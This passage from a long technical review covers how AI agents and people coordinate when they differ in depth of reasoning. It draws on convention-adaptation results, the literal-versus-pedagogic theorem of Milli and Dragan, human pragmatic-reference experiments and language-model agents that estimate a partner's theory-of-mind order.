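| Matching | Rigid | 37.4 | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Matching | Adaptive | 24.0 | 25.7 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous | Rigid | 56.5 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| Rendezvous | Adaptive | 53.7 | 53.1 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | Rigid | 38.9 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay | Adaptive | 14.5 | 3.3 | 53.7 |

The researchers summarize ConventionPlay's gain with adaptive partners as 10% to 50% and its loss with rigid ones as 0% to 5%, but the full results vary a little more. In the six settings where some conventions pay more than others, ConventionPlay leads the best competing method by 3 to 39 points with adaptive partners. With rigid partners, it is never a full point behind in five of those settings, but it is 7 points behind in the sixth, a variant of Task-Relay.

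The adaptive partners in the table learned in the same way as ConventionPlay's own training partners, which gives ConventionPlay an advantage. With hand-written adaptive partners, it led the next-best method by only 1.3 points in the matching game, but still by 9 points in the rendezvous game and 34 in Task-Relay.

ConventionPlay's probing explains both its gains and its drawbacks. When a rigid partner kept choosing the least valuable action in the matching game, most other agents matched it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay first tried other actions for three to six rounds.

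A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose the partner's convention pays $a$ per round, a better one pays $b$, and $T$ rounds remain. Probing takes $n$ rounds that pay nothing, and the partner is able to follow with probability $p$. Accepting the partner's convention earns $aT$. Probing earns $(T-n)[pb + (1-p)a]$, which is more when

$$p > \frac{an}{(b-a)(T-n)}.$$

If the better convention gives twice the reward per round, 20 rounds remain and probing takes three of them, probing is worthwhile when the partner has more than an 18% chance of being able to follow. If only five rounds remain, or the better convention gives only 10% more reward, probing isn't worthwhile even if the partner is certain to follow.

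### The deadlock in Task-Relay

In Task-Relay, SyKLRBR scored 87.6 with rigid partners and 8.6 with adaptive ones even when all five ways of building the object gave the same reward, so its failure has little to do with finding the best convention. Sriraman and colleagues attribute it to a deadlock in which both agents repeat noncommittal moves, each waiting for the other to choose.

Training only with rigid partners doesn't always lead to deadlock. Fictitious Co-Play scored 82.7 with adaptive partners in the same setting, just behind ConventionPlay's 83.2. But when the conventions had different rewards, Fictitious Co-Play's results varied greatly between training runs, so it may have avoided the deadlock partly by luck.

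SyKLRBR trained with adaptive partners, but those partners had learned to follow every convention, while the test partners could follow only some. Training with adaptive partners may therefore not be enough if those partners are more flexible than the ones the agent will meet.

The result provides little evidence about Hanabi. Sriraman and colleagues describe SyKLRBR as having each level respond equally to all lower levels, whereas in Cui and colleagues' work each level responds to the one just below. They also built a two-level version on partners with fixed conventions instead of a random player, and it scored 5.9 in the same test. A Hanabi player also has to hint, discard or play on every turn, so two players can't both wait indefinitely.

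### Which mistake costs more

In these games, mistaking an adaptive partner for a rigid one does more harm than the reverse. An agent that makes this mistake either waits for a partner who is also waiting or settles for a poor convention when the partner would have followed a better one. An agent that mistakes a rigid partner for an adaptive one wastes a few rounds probing.

Biswas and colleagues also tested a game in which two agents on a grid have to reach one of three fruits and collect it together. Agents that had trained with level-0 partners succeeded in 93% to 95% of episodes with level-0 partners but in only 38% to 58% with new level-1 partners. NestRL's level-2 agent, which expects its partners to adapt and had trained only with level-1 partners, succeeded in 86% of episodes with new level-1 partners. With level-0 partners, which don't adapt, it succeeded in 94%, about the same rate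 as the agents that had trained with them.

The loss stays small only if a wrong move does little harm and the agent can switch to its partner's convention. A cook can put down an onion, but a Hanabi player who experiments with an uncertain card may lose a life. A leader that never switched would match a rigid partner only when it happened to choose the same convention.

Two leaders can also coordinate poorly with each other. In an earlier version of *ConventionPlay*, from April 2026, copies of the agent playing together earned 60% of the available score in a matching game with unequal payoffs, while copies of SyKLRBR earned 92%. The agent had no such disadvantage in the rendezvous game. The same problem could arise with a person who likes to lead. Neither project tested its agents with level-2 partners from outside its own training.

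ConventionPlay's tests didn't involve people, and the NestRL study didn't separate people who adapt from people who insist. Older experiments with robots examined this difference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick toward one of two bottles, while the robot has reason to prefer the other. The robot first moves straight ahead, between the bottles. It then moves to its preferred bottle if the person changes direction to match, or to the person's bottle if the person insists.

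This robot performed better than one that always followed the person, because many people were willing to adapt, and people trusted both robots about equally. A third robot ignored the person and always went to its preferred bottle. It performed best by definition, since success meant reaching that bottle, but people trusted it less. Leading a person who doesn't want to follow therefore lowers their trust, which game scores don't measure.

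## Assuming too much or too little depth

An agent that overestimates how deeply its partner reasons can read messages into actions that carry none, while an agent that underestimates it can ignore messages the partner meant to send. A 2019 theorem seems to make ignoring messages the safer mistake, but it doesn't establish which mistake does more harm with any given person.

The theorem comes from *Literal or Pedagogic Human* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), which studies robots that have to learn a person's goal by watching. In the numbering of earlier sections, level 0 is a *literal* person, who acts directly on the goal and ignores the observer. A literal robot (level 1) assumes that it is watching such a person. A *pedagogic* person (level 2) also chooses actions that will inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot (level 3) assumes that the person is pedagogic.

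### A walk on the grass

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may cross the grass. It watches a person who knows the rule walk to a destination. If the grass is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. If it is allowed, both routes are equally good, so a literal person takes the grass half the time. A pedagogic person always takes it, to show the robot that the grass is allowed.

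A person on the grass settles the question for either robot. The robots differ when the person takes the pavement. If both rules are equally likely beforehand, the literal robot concludes that the grass is allowed with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The pedagogic robot puts this probability at 0, because a pedagogic person would have used the grass.

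A standard way to grade such beliefs is the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the robot gave to the truth. A perfect score is 0, and being certain of something false scores minus infinity. The expected scores are:

- Both pedagogic: the robot is always certain and always right, so the score is 0.
- Literal robot, pedagogic person: the robot has doubts only when the grass is forbidden, which gives $\tfrac12 \ln \tfrac23 \approx -0.20$.
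- Both literal: a quarter of the time the grass is allowed but the person takes the pavement anyway, which gives $\tfrac14 \ln \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac23 \approx -0.48$.
- Pedagogic robot, literal person: in that same quarter of cases, the robot is certain that the grass is forbidden, so the expected score is minus infinity.

The infinite penalty comes from the robot's certainty. If each robot only had to guess the rule, both would guess "forbidden" after seeing someone take the pavement, and both would be right every time with a pedagogic person and three times in four with a literal one. Their difference in confidence matters when it affects what they do next. The literal robot still has a reason to ask about the grass, while the pedagogic robot doesn't because it is already certain.

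A robot can also account for both kinds of people. If it believes that a share $q$ of people are pedagogic, then after seeing the pavement it assigns probability $(1-q)/(3-q)$ to the grass being allowed.

| Robot's belief about people | Score with a literal person | Score with a pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| All literal | −0.48 | −0.20 |
| Half pedagogic | −0.51 | −0.11 |
| 90% pedagogic | −0.79 | −0.02 |
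| All pedagogic | −∞ | 0 |

A robot that believes half of people are pedagogic does 0.04 worse with literal people and 0.09 better with pedagogic ones. A little doubt about whether people are pedagogic thus removes most of the risk of assuming that they are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a related result by Skalse and Abate. They found that learning a goal from behavior tolerates no error in the model of the person if the model assumes optimal choices, but tolerates a range of errors if the model assumes noisy choices that follow the logit rule.

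Uncertainty about the partner has a drawback of its own when the agent must also send messages. For example, the cognitive hierarchy agent in Hanabi got little practice at hinting.

### The theorem

Let $H_0$ be the literal person's policy and $R_0$ the literal robot's, which is a best response to $H_0$. The pedagogic person's policy $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, and the pedagogic robot's policy $R_1$ is a best response to $H_1$. (The subscripts count people and robots separately.) If both players receive the same score $J$, then

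$$J(H_1,R_1) \;\geq\; J(H_1,R_0) \;\geq\; J(H_0,R_0) \;\geq\; J(H_0,R_1).$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. $R_1$ is a best response to $H_1$, so $R_0$ can't do better with $H_1$.
2. $H_1$ improves on $H_0$, or at least equals it, when the robot is $R_0$.
3. $R_0$ is a best response to $H_0$, so $R_1$ can't do better with $H_0$.

A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore scores at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the second pair as always scoring worse, but the inequalities allow ties.

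The proof works for any starting policy, not just an $H_0$ that ignores the robot, so the same three lines hold with $k$ in place of 0 and $k+1$ in place of 1. The person doesn't need to be fully rational, because each new human policy only has to do at least as well as the previous one when paired with the robot the new policy responds to.

That condition is hard to meet because the person must have adapted to this particular robot. A person who brings habits from other partners may do worse with a literal robot than a beginner would. The proof also compares only neighboring values of $k$. A person two rounds ahead could use signals that a literal robot misreads. Similarly, Fukushima and Puphal's level-1 Hanabi agent did worse with a level-5 partner than with a copy of itself. The theorem doesn't cover collisions between two players of equal depth, such as two cooks who both go for the dishes.

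### Worst cases and regrets

The theorem compares two pairs that differ in both the person and the robot, but a designer can choose only the robot. For a given person, the relevant quantity is the robot's *regret*, which is how much it loses by assuming the wrong depth. A literal robot's regret with a pedagogic person is $J(H_1,R_1) - J(H_1,R_0)$, and a pedagogic robot's regret with a literal person is $J(H_0,R_0) - J(H_0,R_1)$. The theorem guarantees that neither is negative, but it doesn't establish which is larger.

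Suppose the four scores, in the theorem's order, are 10, 1, 1 and 0.9. They satisfy every inequality. The literal robot has the better worst case, 1 compared with 0.9. But assuming too much depth costs only 0.1, while assuming too little costs 9. If a share $p$ of people are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot does better on average when

$$p > \frac{\text{regret of assuming too much}}{\text{regret of assuming too much} + \text{regret of assuming too little}},$$

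which here is $0.1/9.1$, or about 1.1%. A designer who expected even one person in fifty to be teaching the robot should choose the pedagogic one, unless only the worst case matters.

These scores are made up, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a small game with the same pattern. The paper is partly a reply to Milli and Dragan, and it defends the pedagogic assumption.

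A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, starting with the person. Only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. A literal person always places a block at the side when building the wide shape, and chooses between the side and the top at random when building the tall shape.

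If a literal robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.3, a block at the side raises this to $0.3/(0.3 + 0.35) \approx 0.46$. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top, the robot adds a block at the side. The pair builds the tall shape either way, so a person who wants the wide one cannot get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this happens whenever the initial probability of the wide shape is below 1/3, however rational the robot believes the person to be.

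A pedagogic person starts at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. A pedagogic robot that expects this code gets both shapes right. Working out the average scores from these rules gives:

| Initial probability of the wide shape | Both pedagogic | Literal robot, pedagogic person | Both literal | Pedagogic robot, literal person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
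| 0.1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

At 0.3, assuming too little depth loses 0.6 and assuming too much loses 0.1, so the pedagogic robot is the better choice if more than one person in seven is pedagogic. At 0.1, the losses are 0.2 and 0.7, and the pedagogic robot is better only if more than 78% of people are pedagogic. The losses are equal at 0.2. Above 1/3, the two robots behave identically, so neither assumption loses anything. Which mistake is worse can therefore depend on the robot's initial expectations, even when the game stays the same.

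Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that even if the model of the person is wrong, a pedagogic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. In this game, however, the pedagogic robot puts its block at the side whatever the person does, and the person has control because their own block determines the shape. Someone who understands this can build either shape, but a literal person who wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side gets the wide one.

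The code can also easily fail to emerge. When the initial probability is below 1/3, a literal robot that never makes mistakes builds the tall shape after either first move, so the person gains nothing by signaling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get around this by having the person plan for a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. The more reliable that robot is, the smaller the advantage of the signaling move, and the more precisely the person has to choose for the code to emerge. They tested the method only in calculations, so we don't know whether people would find the code.

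### Sixty demonstrators

Milli and Dragan tested their theorem on human behavior. They used recordings from an experiment that Ho, Littman and colleagues describe in *Showing versus Doing* (2026), first presented in 2016. Sixty people moved through a grid toward a goal, crossing white tiles and tiles of three colors. Each of the three colors was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, which makes eight possible rules, and the participants knew which one applied.

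One group earned points only for their own moves. The second group, the teachers, also learned that someone would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that the watcher's points would be added to their own bonus. The teachers returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group, and spent more of their time on colored tiles once they had reached one. They still won about as many points on the grid as the first group.

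Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard learning algorithm that assumes a literal person. The algorithm recovered the rules better from the teachers' paths than from the others. The theorem's middle inequality thus held for real people, who had never interacted with the algorithm and hadn't adapted to it.

Milli and Dragan had their two robots guess which of the eight rules applied. They modeled a pedagogic person as maximizing points on the grid plus a bonus for raising a literal robot's belief in the correct rule. When simulated people followed the models exactly, the pedagogic robot did best with pedagogic people, as expected. With the recordings, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people, which also agrees with the theorem.

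But even with the people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The theorem ranks the pedagogic robot higher with these people because it assumes that the robot responds perfectly to the real person. The robot in the experiment responded perfectly only to a model of that person.

One possible reason is that some of the teachers weren't teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

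In another model, each person switches between literal and pedagogic moves. For the teachers as a group, an even mixture fitted best, and far better than either pure model. The pedagogic robot was 97% accurate with simulated people who all used that even mixture, but again only 90% accurate when each simulated person used a mixture fitted to one real teacher. Differences between people therefore lowered its accuracy more than the average amount of literal behavior did.

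This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. People must also depart from the model in other ways. In a separate experiment by Ho and colleagues, for example, people walked to one of three goals. For one goal, their model predicted no difference between showing the goal and simply reaching it, yet people who were showing it took a swerving path about three times as often.

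The experiment had only about 30 teachers, one task and one model of teaching. It is good evidence that a robot shouldn't rely on this model, but weaker evidence that a robot shouldn't expect people to teach. The scoring probably also favored the pedagogic robot somewhat, because it counted only whether the robot's best guess was right and gave no extra penalty for overconfidence, which caused all the harm in the grass example.

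### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, the mixture of literal and pedagogic moves, but the robot did no better. They explain why this can happen by separating two tests of a model. A predictive test measures the probability the model assigns to a person's actions given the goal, while an inferential test measures the probability it assigns to the true goal given the actions. A robot that has to learn goals needs to do well on the inferential test.

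Their proof uses two goals and three actions. In nine observations, people with goal 1 choose action A twice and action B once, and people with goal 2 choose B twice and C four times. Two models give these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

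Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and gives the nine actions four times as much probability as model 2 does. But only B leaves any doubt about the goal, and with equal priors, model 1 treats B as a coin flip. It therefore gives the true goals behind the three Bs a combined probability of $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. Model 2 considers goal 2 twice as likely after a B, which gives $(1/3)(2/3)^2 \approx 0.148$. (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but only two of the Bs came from goal 2.)

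Model 2 does better here partly by luck, because its mistake cancels an error in the robot's priors. The robot assumes that the goals are equally common, but goal 2 is twice as common in the data. With the right priors, model 1 would do just as well. That explanation probably doesn't apply to the tile experiment, where both groups demonstrated all eight rules.

A mismatch can arise even with correct priors. A model of walkers might predict their speed very well but slightly misjudge how often they use the grass when it is allowed. If speed has nothing to do with the rule, the model can predict behavior better overall than another model and still mislead a robot about whether the grass is allowed. Similarly, a human proxy in Hanabi that predicts more moves correctly isn't necessarily a better guide to what a hint means.

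### People as interpreters

Newer experiments put people in the robot's position. In one common task, a participant sees three objects and a message from an earlier player, and must work out which object it refers to. Suppose the objects are a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle, and the message is "red". The sender could also have said "triangle", but had no message for "square".

The sender has only one option for the square, as with forbidden grass in the earlier example, but two for the triangle. "Red" therefore means the square with probability 2/3 if a literal sender picks any true message at random, and with certainty if the sender always picks the clearest message.

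Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, told some participants that the sender was an adult and others that it was a four-year-old. Participants divided 100 points among the objects. In the larger of two experiments, with 160 people, they gave the equivalent of the red square an average of 70.7 points when the sender was an adult and 62.2 when it was a child.

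People therefore look for more or less meaning in a message depending on what kind of partner they think they have. Mayn and colleagues describe this with a weight on the possibility that the sender is pragmatic, which works exactly like $q$ in the grass example. However, many participants split their points evenly between the two red objects, even though a listener who was sure that the child was literal should still have given the square 67 points. Assuming too little depth seems to be a common human mistake, and some people go further and overlook what they could learn even from a random sender's message.

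Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, measured how much people differ. They gave 254 people easy problems like this one and harder ones. In the harder ones, the sender says "red" when the objects are a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle. A sender who meant the triangle could have said "triangle", which fits nothing else, so "red" should mean the red circle. Working this out requires assuming that the sender tries to be clear, because a literal sender would be equally likely to say "red" for either red object.

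About 34% of participants were near chance on the easy problems, 26% solved mainly the easy ones, and 40% did well on both the easy and the harder ones. These groups are not sharply separated, and some people probably landed in a higher group by lucky guessing. People who scored higher on tests of logical reasoning and of understanding other minds did better, but working memory had no clear effect. That result fits slightly poorly with Camerer and colleagues' suggestion that memory limits the number of steps people take. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, which reviews similar studies, also finds no robust tendency toward the deeper kind of reasoning among people new to these games.

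These participants interpreted messages, whereas Ho and colleagues' participants produced them, so the shares of literal and pedagogic people in one group can't be applied directly to the other. But both groups included both types, so an agent that treats everyone as literal or everyone as pedagogic will be wrong about a large minority.

It is also unclear whether people change their behavior for a machine. Mayn and colleagues mention an experiment by Loy and Demberg in which people took a partner's viewpoint into account less when the partner was a computer, and even less when the computer was modern. If people try less hard to be clear to a capable machine, a pedagogic robot will often infer meaning that nobody intended. By contrast, *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people hardly changed their strategies against language models in a competitive game about dividing resources among several battlefields.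 However, half of the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing game did change theirs.

### Two mistakes about one hint

Ann tells Ben that his second card is green. Based on the rules alone, the card is playable with probability 3/10, as in the earlier example. Ann may have meant only to share that fact, or she may follow the convention that a color hint means "play it". The values below are invented for illustration. A successful play gains 1 point, holding the card gains nothing, and a failed play loses $c$ points.

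If Ben assumes too little depth, he holds a card that Ann wanted him to play and misses 1 point. If he assumes too much, he plays a card that she only described, and on average gains $0.3 - 0.7c$, which is negative unless $c$ is small. How confident he should be before playing depends on what a failure costs:

| Invented cost of a failed play | Average result of playing if Ann meant only the color | Play if the chance that she meant "play it" is above |
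|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points, with all three lives left | −0.05 | 5% |
| 2 points, with two lives left | −1.1 | 52% |
| 15 points, with one life left and 15 points on the table | −10.2 | 91% |

The theorem's order holds in every row, but the worse mistake differs between rows. Early in the game, Ben should read a meaning into the hint even if he only weakly suspects one. With one life left, he should play only if he is nearly sure.

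With practiced players, assuming too little depth probably lowers the score over a whole game more than assuming too much. In off-belief learning, level 4 scored about three points more with Clone Bot than level 1, which takes every hint literally. Some of that gain may come from a better match with Clone Bot's particular habits. With a beginner who hints at random, level 4 would lose points by reading the same extra meaning into the hints.

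The risks change when the agent gives the hints. An agent in Ann's seat that assumes too much depth names the color of a playable card and expects Ben to play it. If Ben is a beginner, he holds the card, and the agent has to use another hint to name its rank. An agent that assumes too little depth makes the mistake from the earlier example, where it names the color of the only green 5 to save the card and Ben plays it.

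For the agent giving hints, then, expecting a literal partner can be the more dangerous mistake. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem's pedagogic person has adapted to the literal robot and would know that the robot's color hints aren't instructions to play, whereas Ben learned his convention with other people.

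## Matching a partner's depth during play

Some pairs fail to coordinate because their depths of reasoning don't fit together, regardless of which partner reasons further. The two cooks who both go for the dishes are an example. Such failures arise most easily when two players have to do different things and nothing in the situation determines who does what. An agent that could estimate its partner's depth during play could avoid many of these failures by adjusting its own depth.

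### Two players who must choose differently

Ann and Ben each choose A or B in every round, without talking. Both score 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they are the same. Suppose both have just chosen A.

A player at theory-of-mind order 0 in this game expects the partner to repeat its last choice. A player at any higher order expects a partner one order below:

- Order 0 expects another A, so it switches to B.
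- Order 1 expects the partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.
- Order 2 expects the partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

If Ann is at order 0 and Ben is at order 1, she switches, he stays, and they score. Each then expects the other to stay, so they score in every later round too. Two order-0 players both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and never score. Two order-1 players both always stay with A. An order-2 player makes the same moves as an order-0 player, so those two never score either.

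To succeed, a pair needs one player to switch and the other to stay. Players whose orders are one apart therefore succeed, while those with equal orders or orders two apart fail. An order-3 player would stay, like an order-1 player, so it would also succeed with an order-0 player, even though their orders differ by three.

Players who have to match can get stuck in the same way. If Ann has just chosen A and Ben has chosen B, they swap choices if both are order-0 players and keep their choices if both are order-1. In either case, they continue to fail to match.

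Choosing at random after a failure helps players coordinate, whereas thinking further doesn't if both always do it equally. Suppose Ann flips a coin after every failure and repeats her choice after every success. After a failure, she has an even chance of scoring in the next round, whether Ben is at order 0, 1 or 2 or is also flipping a coin. Over 15 rounds, they fail about once on average and earn about 70 of the 75 available points. A method that estimates the partner's depth has to beat 70 to be worth using in this game.

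### Language models at three depths

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, had language-model agents play this game for 15 rounds, starting from a collision. Each agent predicts its partner's move and then chooses its own. An order-2 agent prompts the model to predict an order-1 partner's move, which requires predicting an order-0 player's move.

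In one version of the game, agents saw only the partner's last choice. In the other, they saw how often the partner had chosen each option. The agents also played three other games:

- In two grid tasks, each agent walks to its own goal, and the two can't share a square or swap squares. On the narrower grid, one agent has to step away from its goal to let the other pass.
- In Overcooked, the two cooks have a perfectly symmetric kitchen, so neither has a natural job.

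The table shows average points for the two versions of the choice game and average steps to finish for the other tasks, where fewer is better. A failed attempt counts as 30 steps on the grids and 100 in Overcooked. Where the orders differ, the figures are averages over both seatings.

| Orders | Points, last choice seen | Points, counts seen | Steps, wider grid | Steps, narrower grid | Steps, Overcooked |
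|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 44.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 97.1 |

Pairs nearly always succeeded when they were matched and nearly always failed when they were mismatched. In the choice game, every mismatched pair earned far less than the 37.5 points that two players would earn by choosing at random in every round. The mismatched agents did so badly because they were also predictable. Mu and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is, to only 0.1.

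They tested this by adding a third action, C, and raising the temperature to 0.9. Partners still scored whenever their choices differed, so two of the three replies to any choice now worked, and random play would earn 50 points. When agents saw only the last choice, orders 0 and 1 still averaged about 74. Orders 1 and 2, which should also coordinate well, averaged only 54, less than the 65 of orders 0 and 2, which should be mismatched. An order-2 agent can no longer reliably predict which of two good replies an order-1 partner will pick.

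Matching depth seems to matter less when many actions are acceptable or when players are less consistent, though this experiment changed both at once. The effect would probably also be smaller in ordinary kitchens, which are rarely symmetric (one cook is often closer to the onions, for example).

All the agents with a set order used Llama 3.3 70B, which is well behind current models, and no people took part. The experiments show what happens to players who follow these rules, but not how many people follow them.

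### Counting each predictor's mistakes

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order as it plays. On every turn:

1. Three predictors, one each for orders 0, 1 and 2, predict the partner's next move.
2. The agent adopts one of the predictions.
3. It makes the move that fits best with that prediction.
4. It sees what the partner really did and counts an error against every predictor that was wrong.

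Mu and colleagues tried two standard rules for the second step. *Follow-the-Leader* uses the predictor that has made the fewest errors. *Hedge* gives each predictor a weight, starting at 1, and picks a predictor at random with probability proportional to its weight. Each time a predictor makes an error, Hedge multiplies its weight by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate that they set to 1.

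Suppose a Hedge agent and an order-1 partner have both just chosen A. The predictors for orders 0 and 2 expect B, and the predictor for order 1 expects A. With equal weights, the agent expects B with probability 2/3, and in that case it stays with A. The partner stays too, so they collide. The wrong predictors' weights fall to $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and the probability of trusting the order-1 predictor rises from 0.33 to

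$$\frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-1}} \approx 0.58.$$

If the agent collides with this partner again, the probability rises to 0.79. With two actions, the rule works like Bayes' rule assuming the correct predictor is right 73% of the time, because 0.73/0.27 is about $e$.

The agent stops learning about its partner's order after their first success, because all three predictors then correctly predict that the partner will repeat its choice. The agent can therefore finish the game coordinating perfectly but with only a vague idea of its partner's order.

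The next table averages both seatings and shows points for the version in which agents see only the last choice.

| Partner | Points, Follow-the-Leader | Points, Hedge | Steps on narrower grid, Follow-the-Leader | Steps on narrower grid, Hedge | Steps in Overcooked, Follow-the-Leader | Steps in Overcooked, Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 75 | 73.1 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 44.4 | 47.0 |
| Order 1 | 70 | 70.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 52.0 | 55.4 |
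| Order 2 | 75 | 72.9 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 46.5 | 46.9 |
| A copy | 0 | 68.2 | 27.2 | 8.6 | 51.2 | 50.5 |

Two Follow-the-Leader agents never score in the choice game. At first, no predictor has made an error, and both agents trust order 0. Each expects the other to switch, so both stay. Orders 0 and 2 now each have an error, so both agents trust order 1, expect the other to stay, and switch. This gives order 1 an error too, so the three predictors are tied again and the cycle restarts. Each agent corrects its estimate sensibly after every round, but the other makes the same correction at the same time. Hedge agents break this cycle because they sometimes pick different predictors by chance.

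The scores for the choice game follow almost entirely from the rules. Calculating Hedge's expected score by hand gives 73.1 points with a partner of order 0 or 2, 69.9 with a partner of order 1 and 68.6 with a copy of itself, very close to what Mu and colleagues measured. Compared with the coin flipper's 70, Hedge gains about 3 points with two kinds of partner and nothing with the others. The grid tasks and Overcooked are better evidence for the method, because in those tasks an agent has to work out where its partner is going before it can get out of the way.

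In Overcooked, Mu and colleagues also added two partners that weren't language models: a planner supplied with the game and an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a population. When all these agents played with one another, the Follow-the-Leader version averaged 48.1 steps, the reinforcement learning agent 49.1, and the agents with fixed orders 56 to 65. The reinforcement learning agent thus did about as well as the adaptive Follow-the-Leader version, though it makes no explicit estimate of anyone's depth.

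### Senders and receivers

The Follow-the-Leader deadlock depends on both players having the same role. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated a game whose partners have different roles. A sender and a receiver each have a token on a three-by-three board. Only the sender knows where both tokens should end up. The sender moves first, and the path of its token is the only message it can send.

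Two order-0 players draw conflicting conclusions from the same mistake. Suppose the sender traces a path to mean "top right" and the receiver wrongly goes to the middle right. An order-0 sender concludes that this path sends the receiver to the middle right and will use it for that square next time, but an order-0 receiver concludes that the path means any square except that one. An order-1 receiver avoids the problem by working out what the sender now expects.

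The simulated agents keep a level of confidence in each order they can use, up to their maximum, and adjust it according to how well that order predicted the partner. This table shows how many attempts failed, on average, before a pair had succeeded with all 56 possible goals:

| | Receiver up to order 0 | Receiver up to order 1 | Receiver up to order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender up to order 0 | 771 | 49 | 290 |
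| Sender up to order 1 | 221 | 139 | 108 |
| Sender up to order 2 | 258 | 52 | 144 |

Pairs whose orders differ by one mostly do best, but their results depend on which partner is deeper. An order-1 receiver with an order-0 sender fails 49 times, while an order-0 receiver with an order-1 sender fails 221 times, more often than a pair of order-1 players or a pair of order-2 players.

A shared habit helped more than extra depth did. In a second set of simulations, where senders preferred short paths through the receiver's target, failures fell from 49 to 7 for an order-0 sender with an order-1 receiver, and to zero for an order-2 sender with a receiver of order 1 or 2. The order-2 sender also avoids ambiguous paths. To point to the top right square and finish at the top left, it could go right, up, left and left, but the receiver might think it meant the middle right square, so it goes up,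 right, left and left instead.

De Weerd and colleagues cite an experiment by De Ruiter and others in which pairs of people succeeded in more than 95% of ordinary trials of this game. Senders typically went to the receiver's target first, paused there, and then moved to their own. The simulations suggest that people succeed largely because they share such habits from the start, much as a salient label at level 0 can lead two players to the same choice.

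### Hunters and drivers

Estimating a partner's depth predates language-model agents. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) used a stag hunt, in which a hunter can catch a rabbit alone but needs a partner to catch a more valuable stag. They call depth "order" and number it from 1. An order-1 hunter assumes that the other hunter moves at random, so order 1 corresponds to level 1 in a hierarchy with a random level 0.

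In their simulations, low-order hunters pursue the rabbit and high-order hunters pursue the stag. Two high-order hunters cooperate well, so equal depth does no harm here. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (2021) similarly finds, in a related model, that hunters value the stag more as their shared depth increases.

Yoshida and colleagues estimate a player's order by comparing how probable the observed moves are under each order. When the simulated hunters kept to fixed orders, the correct order became clear only after about 60 moves, because the first part of the route led toward both the rabbit and the stag.

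The best reply to order $k$ is order $k+1$, so two hunters who estimate each other's order and try to stay one ahead would keep raising their orders forever. The model prevents this by giving each hunter a limit $K$. A hunter never estimates its partner's order as higher than $K$, so its own order never exceeds $K+1$.

Six people then played 40 rounds each with computer hunters. One computer hunter mostly chased rabbits, and the other pursued the stag even when a rabbit was close. A model in which people kept estimating their partner's order fit their choices better than any model with a fixed order. This is good evidence that people adjust to a partner during play, though the group was very small.

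The estimated limit of $K = 5$ is less informative, even though it looks much deeper than the one or two steps common in laboratory games. The computer hunters never went above order 5, so people had no reason to consider anything higher. In the simpler simulated hunt, orders 4 and above were also nearly identical.

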